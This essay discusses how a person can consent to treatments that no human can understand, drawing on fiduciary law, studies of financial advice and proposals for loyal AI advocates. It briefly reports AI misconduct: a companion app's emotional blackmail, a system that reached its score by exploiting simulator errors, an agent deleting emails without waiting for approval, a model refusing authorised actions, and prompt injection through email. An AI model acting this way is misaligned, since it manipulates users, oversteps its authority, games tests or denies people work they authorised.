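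If the intermediary also recommends a decision, Ana can rely on its judgment where she cannot judge for herself. She could still reject its advice, as the wife may reject her solicitor's. Refusing a treatment it recommends causes no difficulty, but accepting one it advises against does. The wife who ignores her solicitor at least understands that she could lose her house. If Ana accepts a treatment against advice, her consent rests only on the proposer's word, not on her own understanding or that of anyone working for her.

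That is a good argument for giving the intermediary a veto over the parts of a permanent treatment that she can't understand. Both of them would have to agree before it went ahead. The veto wouldn't cover trade-offs she can judge. If the intermediary could tell her that the worst effect was a one-in-fifty chance of deafness, the risk would be hers to take, whatever it thought of her choice. This veto is wider than the donor advocate's, which concerns only pressure and information, but much narrower than a guardian's power, because the intermediary could never make her accept anything.

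A veto can also do harm, since a wrong refusal could deprive Ana of years of health. An intermediary may be too cautious if people blame it for the harm it allows but never for the benefits it blocks. Ana could replace it, but the veto would mean little if she could keep replacing intermediaries until one agreed. A sensible rule would require any replacement to first hear why the previous one refused. Even so, for an irreversible choice it seems better to risk a mistaken veto than a mistaken yes, because Ana can usually ask again next year.

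Giving an intermediary the power to consent suits decisions that are small, urgent or easy to undo. Suppose a treatment takes several hours and the dose needs adjusting every few seconds. Ana can't approve each adjustment, so it makes sense to let the intermediary do it within limits she has set. But the decision to start the treatment includes a trade-off that she is best placed to judge. If the intermediary made that decision for her, she would also have no chance to change her mind unless the treatment was delayed.

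### Revocation, delay and reversible trials

The UN committee says that a person must be able to refuse, change or end support at any time. Ana needs the same freedom, but it protects her only until the treatment happens. It could also work against her if the proposer persuaded her to dismiss an intermediary that was about to veto the treatment. One solution is to let her withdraw consent immediately, but make her wait before a permanent treatment can go ahead without the veto. She could still stop listening to the intermediary whenever she liked.

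A cooling-off period between agreement and treatment would help for similar reasons. Consumer law gives people time to cancel some purchases, such as those from door-to-door sellers, partly because pressure wears off. Given a few months, Ana could get a second opinion, talk to her sister and see whether she still wanted the treatment when nobody was urging her to have it. She is healthy, so a delay would do her little harm. But waiting would not give her the concepts she lacks, so she would understand the treatment no better.

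A reversible trial might help. If the proposer could make a version that wears off after six months, Ana might experience an effect that nobody had been able to describe to her and decide whether she minded it. The trial would also be easier to consent to than the permanent treatment, because she could at least understand that the change would end.

Trials have limits, though. Some effects might take twenty years to appear, and others might be too subtle for Ana to notice. She would also have to take the proposer's word that the change wears off, unless her intermediary could check. Most awkwardly, the treatment might change what she cares about. Before starting, she could write down what matters most to her and ask her sister to watch for differences. If she came out of the six months calmer, delighted with the treatment and no longer interested in the garden she used to love, her sister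 would notice. It would be much harder to say whether that Ana or the earlier one should decide about making the change permanent.

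## Fiduciary duty and whether it keeps advisers loyal

Ana could carefully limit her intermediary's powers and still find that it used them for someone else's benefit. When one person has to rely on another whom she can't supervise, the law often makes the more powerful party a fiduciary, who must use that power for her benefit. Trustees, lawyers, doctors and company directors are the standard examples. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (Benthall and Shekman, 2023) traces the idea back to Hammurabi's Code.

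### When someone becomes a fiduciary

Some people become fiduciaries by taking on a role, such as trustee. In other cases, a court looks at how the two parties dealt with each other. *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (Lange, 2026) lists the facts that count. One party has discretion over interests central to the other's welfare, and the other can't adequately protect herself from how he uses it. He has also undertaken, by words or conduct, to act in her interest, and she reasonably relies on that. Inequality alone isn't enough. An employer has a lot of discretion over his workers' lives, but he hasn't undertaken to run the firm for their benefit.

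The legal scholar Tamar Frankel, whose account *Fiduciary Principles in AI* (Boine, 2023) adopts, adds that monitoring the fiduciary would cost the client too much. A patient who trained as a surgeon to check her surgeon's judgment would have little need for him. She also can't write a contract that covers everything he might find during the operation. Some economically minded lawyers justify fiduciary duties for these reasons alone. On their view, which Benthall and Shekman summarise, the duties stand in for the terms the parties would have agreed if bargaining cost nothing, and a court can review afterwards whether the fiduciary kept to them.

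Ana's reliance on her intermediary is extreme because she had no way to check its reasoning and could write a contract only in her own concepts. If a company sold her the intermediary as a personal advocate, the company would also have trouble denying that it had undertaken to serve her.

### The four duties

Lange divides a fiduciary's duties into loyalty, care, good faith and candour. Other writers treat good faith as part of loyalty, or candour as part of carrying out the other duties.

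Loyalty means acting in the client's interests and not putting one's own, or anyone else's, ahead of them. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of a buyer who sends an agent with $10,000 to buy 100 widgets. If the agent finds them for $9,000, he may not bill her for $10,000 and keep the difference, even though she got what she asked for at the price she expected.

Care means handling the client's affairs with competent and informed judgment, which includes finding out what one needs to know. Good faith means using one's authority only for purposes that fit the relationship. Candour means telling the client the facts she needs to protect herself, at the start and whenever something important changes.

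An adviser can breach the duty of care without breaching the duty of loyalty, or the reverse. A Wisconsin judgment that Boine quotes compares two lawyers. One drafts a will so carelessly that it misses the tax savings his client wanted. He is negligent but not disloyal. The other makes a contract with his client without fully disclosing that it benefits him and may harm her. He is disloyal, however well he drafted the contract.

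### Why the law forbids the conflict itself

Lange notes that a trustee who invests the trust's money in a business she personally profits from breaches her duty of loyalty, even if the business does very well and the beneficiaries end up richer. A strict rule helps because an outsider can't easily tell whether she chose the business because it was good or because it paid her, and she may not know herself. If the beneficiaries had to prove a bad motive every time, the rule would protect only those who could reconstruct her reasoning, and they need a trustee least.

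The law therefore targets conflicts of interest, not the quality of each decision. Under the no-profit rule, a fiduciary must also give up whatever she made from a conflicted deal. According to Lange, a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if she can. If she can't, she must neutralise it so that it doesn't shape her judgment, and if she can't do that either, she must stop the conflicted activity.

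This approach appeals to anyone worried about a comprehension gap because it doesn't depend on following the adviser's reasoning. Ana can't tell whether advice to accept the immune treatment is sound, but her sister, a journalist or a judge could find out that the intermediary's maker earns a commission every time a patient says yes.

The ban on self-dealing usually doesn't apply if the client agrees to it, though, so a fiduciary can often keep a conflict of interest by explaining it and getting her consent. A client who knows the market can judge how much a commission is likely to have affected the advice. Ana could understand that a commission exists, but she wouldn't know what the advice would have been without it. Her consent to the conflict would be nearly as uninformed as her consent to the treatment, so an intermediary that advises on offers no human can understand shouldn't be able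 to rely on such consent.

### Fiduciary rules for people who sell annuities

Some of the best evidence on fiduciary duties comes from American sales of annuities, in which a saver pays an insurer now for income later. *Conflicting Interests and the Effect of Fiduciary Duty* (Egan, Ge and Tang, 2022) examines variable annuities, whose value depends on the investments behind them. Insurers typically pay brokers higher commissions for selling the more expensive ones, and the paper found that sales were four times as sensitive to brokers' interests as to investors'.

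In April 2015 the US Department of Labor proposed a rule that would hold brokers to a fiduciary standard when they dealt with retirement accounts. According to InvestmentNews' *Obama-era fiduciary rule cut sales of expensive annuities*, sales of high-expense variable annuities fell by 52% between the first quarter of 2015 and the first quarter of 2016, while sales of all variable annuities fell by 19%, from $32 billion to $26 billion. The rule hadn't yet taken effect, so the industry was reacting to the prospect of a duty. A federal appeals court threw the rule out in 2018.

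Since total sales fell much less than sales of expensive products, some savers probably bought cheaper annuities instead, but sales figures don't show whether they ended up better off. *Fiduciary Duty and the Market for Financial Advice* (Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi, 2025) comes closer to answering that. It uses records of individual sales of deferred annuities, which start paying out at a later date, and differences between American states in whether common law imposes a fiduciary duty on sellers. The duty raised risk-adjusted returns by 25 basis points (0.25 percentage points), or about $250 a year on savings of $100,000. It also reduced affected firms' entry into the market by 16%.

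The fall in entry could leave some savers without advice if the duty mainly adds paperwork, which drives out good and bad firms alike. If the duty mainly makes poor advice more expensive to give, it should improve advice, as its supporters hope. Bhattacharya and colleagues built a model to separate the two effects and found both. In their simulations, making the duty stricter kept improving the quality of advice.

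So the duty seems to help, but the gain is modest, perhaps because disloyalty is only part of what makes advice bad. In *Costly Financial Advice*, Linnainmaa used detailed data on advisers and their clients and found that advisers sometimes made trades that served only themselves. But most invested their own money just as they invested their clients', chasing recent returns, trading often and preferring expensive managed funds to cheap index funds. They kept doing so after leaving the industry. Most of the difference in what advisers earned came from their beliefs rather than from conflicts of interest.

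These advisers believed their own advice, and a ban on conflicts of interest does not prevent honest mistakes. The duty of care is supposed to cover such mistakes, but it works only if somebody can recognize competent advice. Economists can tell that the advisers were wrong about expensive funds because they have decades of returns to compare. If Ana's intermediary were similarly mistaken about her treatment, no human could spot the error in advance.

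### Telling the client about the conflict

Policymakers seldom ban conflicts of interest outright, and usually require advisers to disclose them. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, in *The Limits of Transparency*, found disclosure in virtually every policy meant to reduce the harm from them. Disclosure is cheap and respects the client's right to choose, and it seems obvious that a warned client will be more careful.

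*The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005) describes an experiment on conflicts of interest and their disclosure. Advisers estimated the value of the coins in a jar and passed their estimates to other participants, who earned more the closer their own guesses came to the true value. Some advisers had a conflict of interest because they earned more if those guesses were high. Only some of the participants they advised knew about the conflict.

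Disclosure made things worse. Participants who knew about the conflict didn't discount the advice enough, and the advisers gave more biased estimates. Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosure made advisers feel morally entitled to exaggerate, because they had given fair warning, and gave them a reason to, because they expected the other person to mark their estimates down. *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011) examined both mechanisms in further experiments.

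Students guessing at coins are in a very different situation from patients and doctors, and later experiments have had different results. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, acknowledge that feedback, sanctions and professional norms may reduce the perverse effects of disclosure. But they argue that the experiments favourable to disclosure often make it unrealistically clear that the adviser is lying on purpose. Doctors who have taken a drug company's money usually believe what they tell their patients.

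Laws requiring disclosure of payments to doctors have had mixed results too, according to *Keeping a Clean Reputation* (2021). After Massachusetts passed a disclosure law, doctors prescribed fewer antidepressants, antipsychotics and statins, both branded and generic, but it isn't clear that this was what patients needed. In states that published the payments, they fell for doctors who had been receiving less than $100 and rose for those who had been receiving more.

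Ana would be worse off than the people guessing at coins. They could see the jar, so a wild estimate might have looked wrong to them. To discount biased advice by the right amount, a person needs some idea of what honest advice would be, and Ana has none.

### The British Steel pension transfers

The studies of annuities measure small differences across large markets. In the British Steel case, thousands of people had to take professional advice before making a permanent decision, and much of that advice was bad.

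Members of the British Steel Pension Scheme had a guaranteed retirement income. In 2017, the scheme was restructured after its sponsor, Tata Steel UK, got into financial difficulty. The 44,000 members given the chance to transfer out had only a limited time to decide whether to give up the guarantee for a pension pot they would have to invest. According to Financial Institutions News, anyone whose pension was worth more than £30,000 had to take advice from an authorised adviser first. The National Audit Office's *Investigation into the British Steel pension scheme* (2022) records that almost 8,000 members left. They took £2.8 billion with them, or about £350,000 each.

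Of the members who transferred, 95% had received regulated advice. mallowstreet's *British Steel pensions* reports that the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates advisers, later estimated that 47% of that advice was unsuitable and 32% was unclear. That leaves only about a fifth that the authority could confirm as suitable. These figures cover only members who transferred, so they don't show how many others received good advice to stay.

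Some members of the British Steel Pension Scheme lost as much as £490,000, according to the BBC's *British Steel pensions*. The first 2,000 or so to claim redress had lost £55.3 million between them but received £37.3 million, because compensation was capped. Financial Planning Today's *Regulated market failed BSPS members says report* adds that the £18 million shortfall fell on 263 people, an average of about £68,000 each.

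Many advisers had a strong financial reason to recommend a transfer because, under contingent charging, their firm received its fee only if the transfer went ahead. An adviser who studied a steelworker's finances and told him to keep his pension earned nothing for the work. International Adviser reports that the authorities banned the practice in October 2020.

The fee wasn't the only cause. The National Audit Office also found that the advice market was unprepared for the restructuring, and that firms responded badly to the rush of customers and adopted bad practices. It's therefore hard to say how much of the 47% the ban would have prevented. But the fee gave careless firms the same incentive as dishonest ones, so careless firms' mistakes would have tended to favour transfer.

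The steelworkers' case is a warning about giving Ana's intermediary a veto. The advice the steelworkers received was also a compulsory step before a permanent choice, and it may have made things worse by making a bad decision look expert-approved. An intermediary paid only when patients accept treatment would have the same bias, and one paid only when they refuse would have the opposite bias. Charging the same fee either way removes this problem, but people then pay even when they are told to do nothing, which some can't afford.

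The members did have one advantage over Ana, because other people understood pensions as well as the advisers did. Reviewers could open an adviser's file, compare the guaranteed income with the pot that replaced it, and judge whether the advice had been suitable, which is how the scandal came to light.

### From information fiduciaries to loyal AI

Jack Balkin, a legal scholar, proposed some years before ChatGPT that the law should treat digital companies as "information fiduciaries". As Boine describes it, companies that collect people's data would owe those people confidentiality, care and loyalty, and could not manipulate them or design products to be addictive. Balkin's argument resembles the one for holding doctors to such duties, since the companies know far more than their users and present themselves as trustworthy.

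Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in 2019 that companies like Facebook already owe duties to their shareholders. Making Facebook less addictive might be good for its users, but it would threaten the company's profits, so its directors would have to fail either users or shareholders. They also pointed out that advertisers, content producers and people who don't use the site have interests of their own. Another worry is that the reassuring label "fiduciary" might take the place of stronger measures.

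A law firm also has owners who want profits and must still be loyal to its clients, so the objection about shareholders is weaker than it looks. But law firms are paid by the people they serve, while Facebook earns its money mainly from advertisers. Boine suggests that companies charge subscriptions so that their income depends on pleasing users. That would help, though a system can also please users by flattering them.

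Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020), in *AI loyalty*, moved the discussion from data to assistants such as Siri and Alexa. They call an AI system loyal to the degree that it is designed to minimise conflicts of interest, disclose any that remain and put the user's interests first. They doubted that disclosure was enough, because companies would bury the disclosures in terms of use that nobody reads or repeat them until everyone ignored them.

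Aguirre and colleagues also hoped that a loyal AI could be more loyal than any human professional, since it would presumably have no salary or pride to protect. This assumes that a system will pursue only the goals its makers intend. Boine gives the example of engineers who in 1998 trained a system to land aircraft in a simulator. It reached its target score every time by exploiting errors in the simulator's physics and never learned to land. A system without greed can therefore still serve neither its user nor its maker.

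Benthall and Shekman turned the principles into a procedure for designers. The designer first identifies the setting in which the system will act and who its clients are. The designer then assesses the clients' best interests, combines them if there are many clients, makes the system loyal to the result, and checks that it meets the field's standards of care. Most of this is manageable for Ana's intermediary, because the setting is medical and there is one client. But an assessment of her best interests must cover effects of the treatment that no designer can describe, and there is no professional standard of care for a treatment that no professional understands.

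### Two recent accounts

Erickson (2026) argues in *Who Does Your AI Work For?* that an assistant designed to seem attentive and knowledgeable invites the kind of trust people place in a doctor, so its behavior should meet a similar standard. It would disclose conflicts of interest, protect what users tell it, and sometimes disagree with them. If someone asked about small-business loans on a platform that had taken money from payday lenders, the assistant would have to reveal the funding. If a conflict were serious enough, it could decline to answer and explain why.

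Erickson doesn't want the assistant to be a moral authority. It could tell an adult about vaping and warn her of the risks, much as the solicitor in *Etridge* explains a bad deal without forbidding it. His treatment of conflicts of interest is less convincing, because he accepts adequate disclosure as one way of dealing with them. The coin-jar evidence suggests that disclosing a conflict in a line at the top of the message could leave the user too trusting, and could make the advice worse if the company feels it has done its duty.

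Lange argues that a user who depends on an assistant also depends on the company that developed it, because the company chose every feature and can change it. He thinks the company takes on fiduciary duties once it has designed a system that presents itself as acting for the user and invites her to rely on it over time. This covers companions, tutors and advisers, and also a general assistant that someone has used for months and trusted with personal information. It doesn't necessarily cover a model that people download and run themselves.

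On this account, a company can breach its duty of loyalty without harming anyone. Lange sorts the signals that companies use to adjust their systems according to whose interests the signals track. Measures of whether users benefited raise no conflict. Satisfaction scores are a poor substitute for benefit, so relying on them is mainly a failure of care, but it becomes disloyal if the company knows the scores mislead and keeps using them because a correction would reduce engagement. When measures of how long users stay are tied to revenue, they put the company in direct conflict with its users.

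Lange proposes that companies separate the teams responsible for engagement from those that design how the system treats people, undergo independent reviews, and record why they made each decision. He doubts that this will always work, because a financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, whereas an assistant trained to keep people engaged has the company's interest built into its judgment. He says a company that can't separate the two has to stop.

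That contrast may be too generous to human advisers. The advisers Linnainmaa studied kept their expensive investing habits after they left the industry and stopped earning commissions. If they had learned those habits from firms that profited from them, the firms' interests would have become part of their judgment too. But a company can retrain a model for everyone at once, and anyone allowed to examine its training records can see what it was rewarded for.

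Lange's duty of care is the most useful part of his account for Ana. It requires a developer to look for harms that users can't see. A developer that could have detected a pattern and didn't has breached its duty, whatever it would have done with the information. The maker of Ana's intermediary might see that patients who had accepted the treatment were gradually losing interest in their friends, which no single patient would notice. Lange acknowledges that the company would have to watch its users closely to find this out. That would give it more power over them and make Erickson's requirement of privacy harder to meet.

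### Who owes Ana the duty

Suppose a company trains Ana's intermediary, her hospital runs it, and an insurer pays for it. If it gives her disloyal advice, she might have a complaint against any of the three, or against the intermediary itself.

The AI advocate is the least suitable holder of a fiduciary duty. Human agents agree to serve, and the law can fine or imprison them if they breach their duty. Riedl and Desai point out that these penalties don't work on software, which has no money to lose. Software can be designed to be loyal, as both Erickson and Aguirre et al. want, but somebody must be answerable for a legal duty. Erickson accepts this and says that the companies designing and deploying the assistants could hold the duty.

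Even when a company has a fiduciary duty, it may be hard to prove disloyalty because courts often require intent. Boine discusses Replika, a companion app once marketed by its makers as a "therapist in your pocket". Some of its characters started romantic relationships with users and used emotional blackmail to stop them from deleting the app. The chief executive said the company had never intended this and blamed generative AI. If Replika's makers were fiduciaries, it isn't clear that a court would find them disloyal. Lange's account partly avoids this problem because a company that fails to monitor its system breaches its duty of care even if it intended no harm.

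Lange says that the duties should follow control. The company that sets the training objectives would owe loyalty in how it sets them, and whoever decides on monitoring and updates would owe care and good faith in those decisions. In Ana's case, that would divide the duties between the company and the hospital. The principle is fair, but she would have to find out who controlled what before she could complain, and the company and the hospital would each have a reason to blame the other.

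It would be better if the hospital owed her every duty and couldn't avoid them by blaming its supplier. A lawyer who hands a case to an incompetent colleague breaches his own duty of care, and the Nuremberg Code doesn't let an experimenter delegate responsibility for consent. The supplier would also answer to her directly for what only it controls, such as the intermediary's training. If the supplier also made the system proposing the treatment, Lange's three levels of response would apply, and the safest would be to eliminate the conflict by using a different supplier.

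A company with millions of users also has to handle conflicts between them. If the treatment were scarce, helping Ana get it might mean another client went without. Trustees with several beneficiaries have a duty of impartiality. Benthall and Shekman explain that this duty allows unequal treatment but forbids decisions based on favouritism or self-interest. That rule suits a trustee better than an advocate. Ana thinks she has someone on her side, as she would with her own lawyer, so the company should at least tell her if it is balancing her interests against other people's.

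### What a court could judge

A court deciding whether Ana's intermediary gave her good advice would have the same trouble understanding the treatment as she does. In an ordinary malpractice case, judges who know little medicine hear from doctors about what a competent doctor would have done. Nobody could give that evidence about Ana's treatment. The court could ask another AI system, but it would need a reason to trust that one.

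Fiduciary law still has some force here because much of it governs conduct that courts can understand. A judge can establish who paid the company, whether its income rose when patients accepted, who ordered the last update and whether anyone told Ana about it. The remedies can also work without an account of her injury. If the treatment had taken something from Ana that nobody has a word for, a court could not put a price on the loss, but it could still order a disloyal company to give up its profits from the deal.

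The duty of care survives only in part. As Boine notes, courts usually recognise a breach only if somebody was injured, and no judge will ever hear a case about an injury that no human can identify. A court could still ask whether the company had tested the system, kept records, followed up with patients and let outsiders review its decisions. Lange's duty to investigate is largely a duty to do these things. A company could do all of them properly and still give bad advice, just as an honest and diligent adviser can be mistaken about funds.

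A purely financial test would also miss some conflicts. Riedl and Desai imagine a shopping agent that buys an item for $450 when another seller offers it for $425, because the agent's maker has a deal with the first seller. An investigator could find that deal in a contract. But a system might also learn to favour its maker's treatments because approving them earned good ratings during training. No contract would record this, and the company might not know about it. A court could order the company to hand over its training data and reward scores, but it would need people or tools to interpret them.

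Boine doubts that courts would set a high enough standard, and wants the US Congress to create AI fiduciaries by statute, with an agency that develops measures of loyalty and carries out routine and surprise audits. An agency could act before Ana was treated, whereas a court would usually rule afterwards, when a permanent change could not be undone. The agency could also compare thousands of cases and notice if one company's intermediary approved treatments from the company's business partners far more often than rival intermediaries did.

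The British Steel case is a reason not to expect too much from such an agency. According to Financial Planning Today, the Financial Conduct Authority had only "limited" insight into the pension transfer market at the time, although its staff could have understood any file they opened. An agency overseeing Ana's intermediary could trace the money and count the approvals, but its staff couldn't tell from reading a recommendation that it was wrong.

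## Proposals for AI advocates that serve one person

Fiduciary duties govern how a company treats Ana, but somebody still has to build the AI advocate that advises her. An AI advocate is an AI system meant to serve one person's interests when she deals with other AI systems or with institutions. Existing proposals mostly concern shopping, office work and online security. None of them covers consent to an offer that no human can understand, so applying them to Ana means extending them.

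### Agents that the user controls

In *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) expect big internet companies to own most AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking travel with little supervision, and to run them for the companies' benefit. They distinguish intermediaries by whether they represent one party or go between two, and by whose interests they advance. A lawyer should represent one party, whereas a matchmaker goes between two. Iago in *Othello* is also a go-between, but he advances his own interests.

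Kapoor and colleagues use the term "agent advocate" for a representative that acts only for its user. It would run on her own computer or on an encrypted private server, so she could control what it did with her data. Small companies would build most of these agents, ideally from models that anyone can download, because a firm that relies on a competitor's model could lose access to it. The agent could read websites for her, compare sellers and negotiate directly with other people's agents.

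Kapoor and colleagues focus more on the institutions around the agent than on how it would learn what its user wants. Each agent would carry credentials showing what it can do and who is responsible for its actions, and perhaps certifying that it owes its user a fiduciary duty. Clearinghouses, similar to the services that settle online payments, would watch for fraud and manipulation and give people a way to complain.

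Credentials would help Ana because she could understand them. Another of their suggestions, made for a different purpose, is that an agent might read a paid article for its user and then provably forget it if she decided not to buy. A proposer that wanted to keep its treatment secret could likewise show the whole design to Ana's advocate, which would give her its opinion and forget the details. The proposer could then no longer use commercial secrecy as a reason to withhold them.

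Seb Krier, who leads policy development and strategy at Google DeepMind, described a similar advocate as "a fiduciary extension of yourself" in a 2025 essay quoted in Sosebee's *Personal-Values Alignment Tech* (2026). It would learn its user's values from long conversations and from settings the user could adjust. Krier thinks the hardest part is making an agent that mostly follows its user's values and producing evidence that it does. Sosebee considers this problem largely unsolved.

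### A model of one person

*Guardian Angels* (Gwern, 2026) proposes a language model trained to imitate one person's personality, values and preferences. The writer Gwern Branwen's great-aunt stopped answering her phone because so many callers were scammers, and she let her daughter screen everything. He expects to need similar help from a machine within a few years. He has founded a company to build the model, so he has a commercial interest in the idea.

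Developers would train the model on everything the person has written, such as emails and chat logs, and keep training it as she wrote more. A correction would therefore change the model permanently, whereas an ordinary chatbot may lose it when the conversation ends. Several versions of the model could answer each question, and if they disagreed, the system would ask her and learn from her reply. Gwern expects the system to ask many questions at first and later only a few hard ones a day. The guardian angel would write drafts, screen messages for fraud and direct other AI agents, while she decided what was worth doing.

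He also suspects it would be harder to trick than a chatbot. A chatbot serves anyone, so it may treat instructions hidden in an email as a legitimate request. A model that imitates one person would be unlikely to send her passwords to a stranger.

Gwern argues that if the model captures a person's values and preferences, she can trust it as much as she trusts herself. But Ana doesn't trust herself to judge the immune treatment. The method also assumes she can always supply the right answer when the model is unsure. She can say whether she likes a draft letter, but she can't answer a question about an effect she has no concept for. Like the preference predictors for unconscious patients, the model could represent her tastes and attitude to risk, but something else would have to understand the treatment. Gwern himself doubts that a guardian angel could oversee millions of superintelligent systems.

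### Separate monitors and trusted operators

The Allodial Foundation, a new organisation working with the Future of Life Foundation, wants to leave the main assistant unchanged and add a second system that reads the conversation. This "fiduciary overlay" would warn the user when the assistant flattered her, had a conflict of interest, sounded too confident or might have made something up, and she would decide what to do. The two would be separate because the companies building the strongest assistants want profit and engagement, so they may not put loyalty to the user first.

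Such a monitor could help Ana without understanding any immunology. It might detect that the proposer spent ten sentences on the benefits and one on the risks, or kept bringing up her fear of old age. It couldn't determine whether a quoted risk of one in fifty was correct. She might also give its warnings too little weight, as people in the coin-jar experiment did with their adviser's known conflict of interest.

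Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes assistants that help people handle difficult situations in ways they will feel good about later. *Some angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* includes a system that flags choices its user could seriously regret. These aims suit most decisions, but Ana's later satisfaction is a poor test of a treatment that might change what she cares about.

Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, has paid more attention to who would run the advocate. Its *Engineering “Loyalty By Design” In Agentic Systems* points out that an AI system can't meet all the obligations of a legal agent by itself. It therefore treats the software and the organisation operating it as one "agentic system". The organisation would have rules that put the consumer first, and would control how the agent used her data, followed instructions, communicated with other agents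 and made payments. *Meet Your Loyal AI Defender*, also from Consumer Reports, illustrates the idea with a comic in which a superhero assistant helps with a purchase, a musty smell and a return.

Ana's operator could be a patients' organisation that earns nothing from treatments. Consumer Reports says that AI agents still need human oversight, especially for decisions that require nuanced judgment. Staff at the patients' organisation could oversee the advocate's funding and authority, but not its medical opinion.

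### What people have built and tested

Most of this work is still at the planning stage. In summer 2026 Gwern was working on the simplest prototype, an existing model trained on about a gigabyte of his writing, including more than a million chat messages. One of his tests is whether it can turn one sentence into an essay he would publish unchanged. The Allodial Foundation was still inviting $50,000 research proposals on how to detect the problems its monitor would flag, and planned to choose among them by 2 October 2026.

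Large companies already sell agents. Amazon's "Buy for Me", introduced in April 2025, can buy goods from other shops without the customer leaving Amazon's app. Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026), in *Designing Loyalty*, say that customers don't learn how the agent weighs Amazon's own products against the alternatives. They found no current requirement that companies disclose such conflicts of interest. A bill that Senator Mark Warner proposed in June 2026 would forbid agents from benefiting their providers at the user's expense, but it was still a discussion draft in August.

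They also describe a failure that didn't involve a conflict of interest. In February 2026 a security researcher at Meta reported that she had told her agent to recommend emails for deletion and wait for her approval, but it deleted them anyway. If Ana gave her advocate the same limited authority, an instruction to wait wouldn't be enough protection. The proposer should require a confirmation that the advocate can't give, such as Ana's signature in front of a nurse.

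Greenwood (2026), working for Stanford's Loyal Agents Initiative, tested a form of loyalty in *Loyal Agent Evals*. He gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, a contract setting out its duties and a file stating what the user had authorised. He then tested it in 47 invented situations, and another language model judged whether each response met the duties. GPT-4o mini passed 33 of the 40 consumer cases and all seven business cases. It also passed every check on whether it gave the user a chance to confirm a transaction.

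These results are weaker evidence of loyalty than the totals suggest. Only two consumer cases and one business case tested whether a seller's payments influenced the agent. The model passed all three, but that is too few to show how often it would resist a bribe. Greenwood also wrote the cases for the test, so they may not resemble what agents meet in practice. The model is old and small, and newer ones might do better.

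One failure Greenwood describes is that the model sometimes refused to do things the user had authorised, to avoid exceeding its authority. This is a small nuisance when someone is ordering groceries, but if Ana's advocate had a veto, the same failure could deprive her of years of health.

Companies have been reluctant to promise loyalty. In April 2026, Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok and found none that accepted defined duties of loyalty. Even Consumer Reports' user agreement disclaims any fiduciary relationship with users. But firms that sell software to lawyers often agree to act as the law firm's confidential agent, because otherwise clients might lose legal protection for their secrets. If lawyers can insist on such terms, a hospital could refuse to buy an advocate from a company that didn't accept duties to patients.

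### Which Ana should the advocate serve?

Suppose Ana has told her advocate for years that she wants to age as her grandmother did and distrusts medicine that promises extra decades. Then a close friend dies at 58, and a month later Ana wants the treatment. The advocate could follow her present wish, follow the view she held for years, or try to serve the person she hopes to become, perhaps someone less ruled by fear.

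In *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, Lang (2025) discusses personalised advice on how to live. The Anchoring Problem, as he calls it, is how an adviser should respond when its user's values change. An adviser that "chases the horizon" adopts whatever values the user holds now, and one that "drops anchor" keeps the values the user started with. Lang finds neither policy satisfactory, because the first would treat every passing mood as a new set of values and the second would prevent people from changing their minds.

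His adviser would model both the user as she is and the person she wants to be, and give advice meant to narrow the difference. Take a woman who wants to be vegetarian but has started eating meat again. If she tells the adviser that she doesn't care about vegetarianism, its model of her may have been wrong, she may have changed, or she may still hold the value and be making excuses. Asking whether she never cared or no longer cares helps separate the first two. Excuses are harder to detect because they can sound just like a real change of mind.

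Lang's answer is "co-reasoning", in which the adviser and the user explain themselves to each other. The adviser expects the user's values to stay the same unless something has changed, and it asks for a fuller explanation when a change is sudden, large and poorly motivated. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the adviser leaves its models as they are. It can't veto the user's decision.

That restriction matters if Ana's advocate can veto the parts of a permanent treatment that she can't understand. If it refused the treatment because it decided that grief was distorting her values, she would have to convince a machine that she had really changed her mind. No capable adult should have to do that before accepting a treatment, so the advocate should base a veto only on facts about the treatment. If it doubts that her new wish will last, it can tell her so, remind her of what she used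 to think and hold her to the cooling-off period she would face anyway. If she still wants the treatment when the period ends, the advocate should accept her present wish.

The person Ana hopes to become is the least reliable guide for her advocate. Lang accepts that people's ideas of their better selves can be incomplete, romantic or contradictory, which gives the advocate room to fill the gaps. He also warns that a user may believe an adviser's description of her because it seems to know her better than she knows herself, and then grow to fit it. To limit the adviser's influence, he proposes that it give only factual answers in neutral language unless the user chooses otherwise.

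Some choices may have no correct preference for the advocate to find. Lang uses the philosopher Chang's idea of a hard choice, in which neither option is better overall and a person has to commit herself to one. Weighing more healthy years against a small risk to something Ana loves might be such a choice. An advocate could make the options clearer, but Ana would still have to choose.

A reversible trial of the treatment could change Ana's values without giving her any reason to change them, whereas a friend's death at least gives her something to think about. Under Lang's rule, if she finished the trial with new priorities she couldn't explain, the advocate would keep its earlier model of her for the time being. It could ask her after the effects wore off, when she would remember both ways of seeing things.

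### Can a weaker advocate protect her?

The proposer might be much more capable than any advocate Ana could get. In a price negotiation, the better bargainer can work out the least the other side will accept and offer only that. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that users could tell their agents to deal only with agents of equal ability. Under that rule, Ana would either never hear an offer from a superintelligent system or need an equally capable advocate. The few companies able to build one might also be the ones making the proposals.

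An advocate built from freely available models would probably start at a disadvantage. Gwern says these models have historically been six to twelve months behind the leading ones. He hopes regular upgrades and an advantage he thinks defenders have will let guardian angels keep up with attackers.

Ana has one advantage over a haggler because she is healthy and can safely refuse treatment. Her advocate doesn't have to outwit the proposer if it can reject anything it can't verify. A weaker advocate would reject more good treatments, so Ana would miss more benefits. This protection fails if the proposer can make a harmful treatment look fully verified.

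If an advocate recognises 80% of harmful treatments, there is a 20% chance that it will approve a single harmful treatment submitted by a proposer. If the proposer submits ten different ones, and the advocate's mistakes are independent, the chance that it approves at least one is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. A proposer might do this without any wish to hurt Ana. If its makers had trained it to win approvals, it could learn which designs pass.

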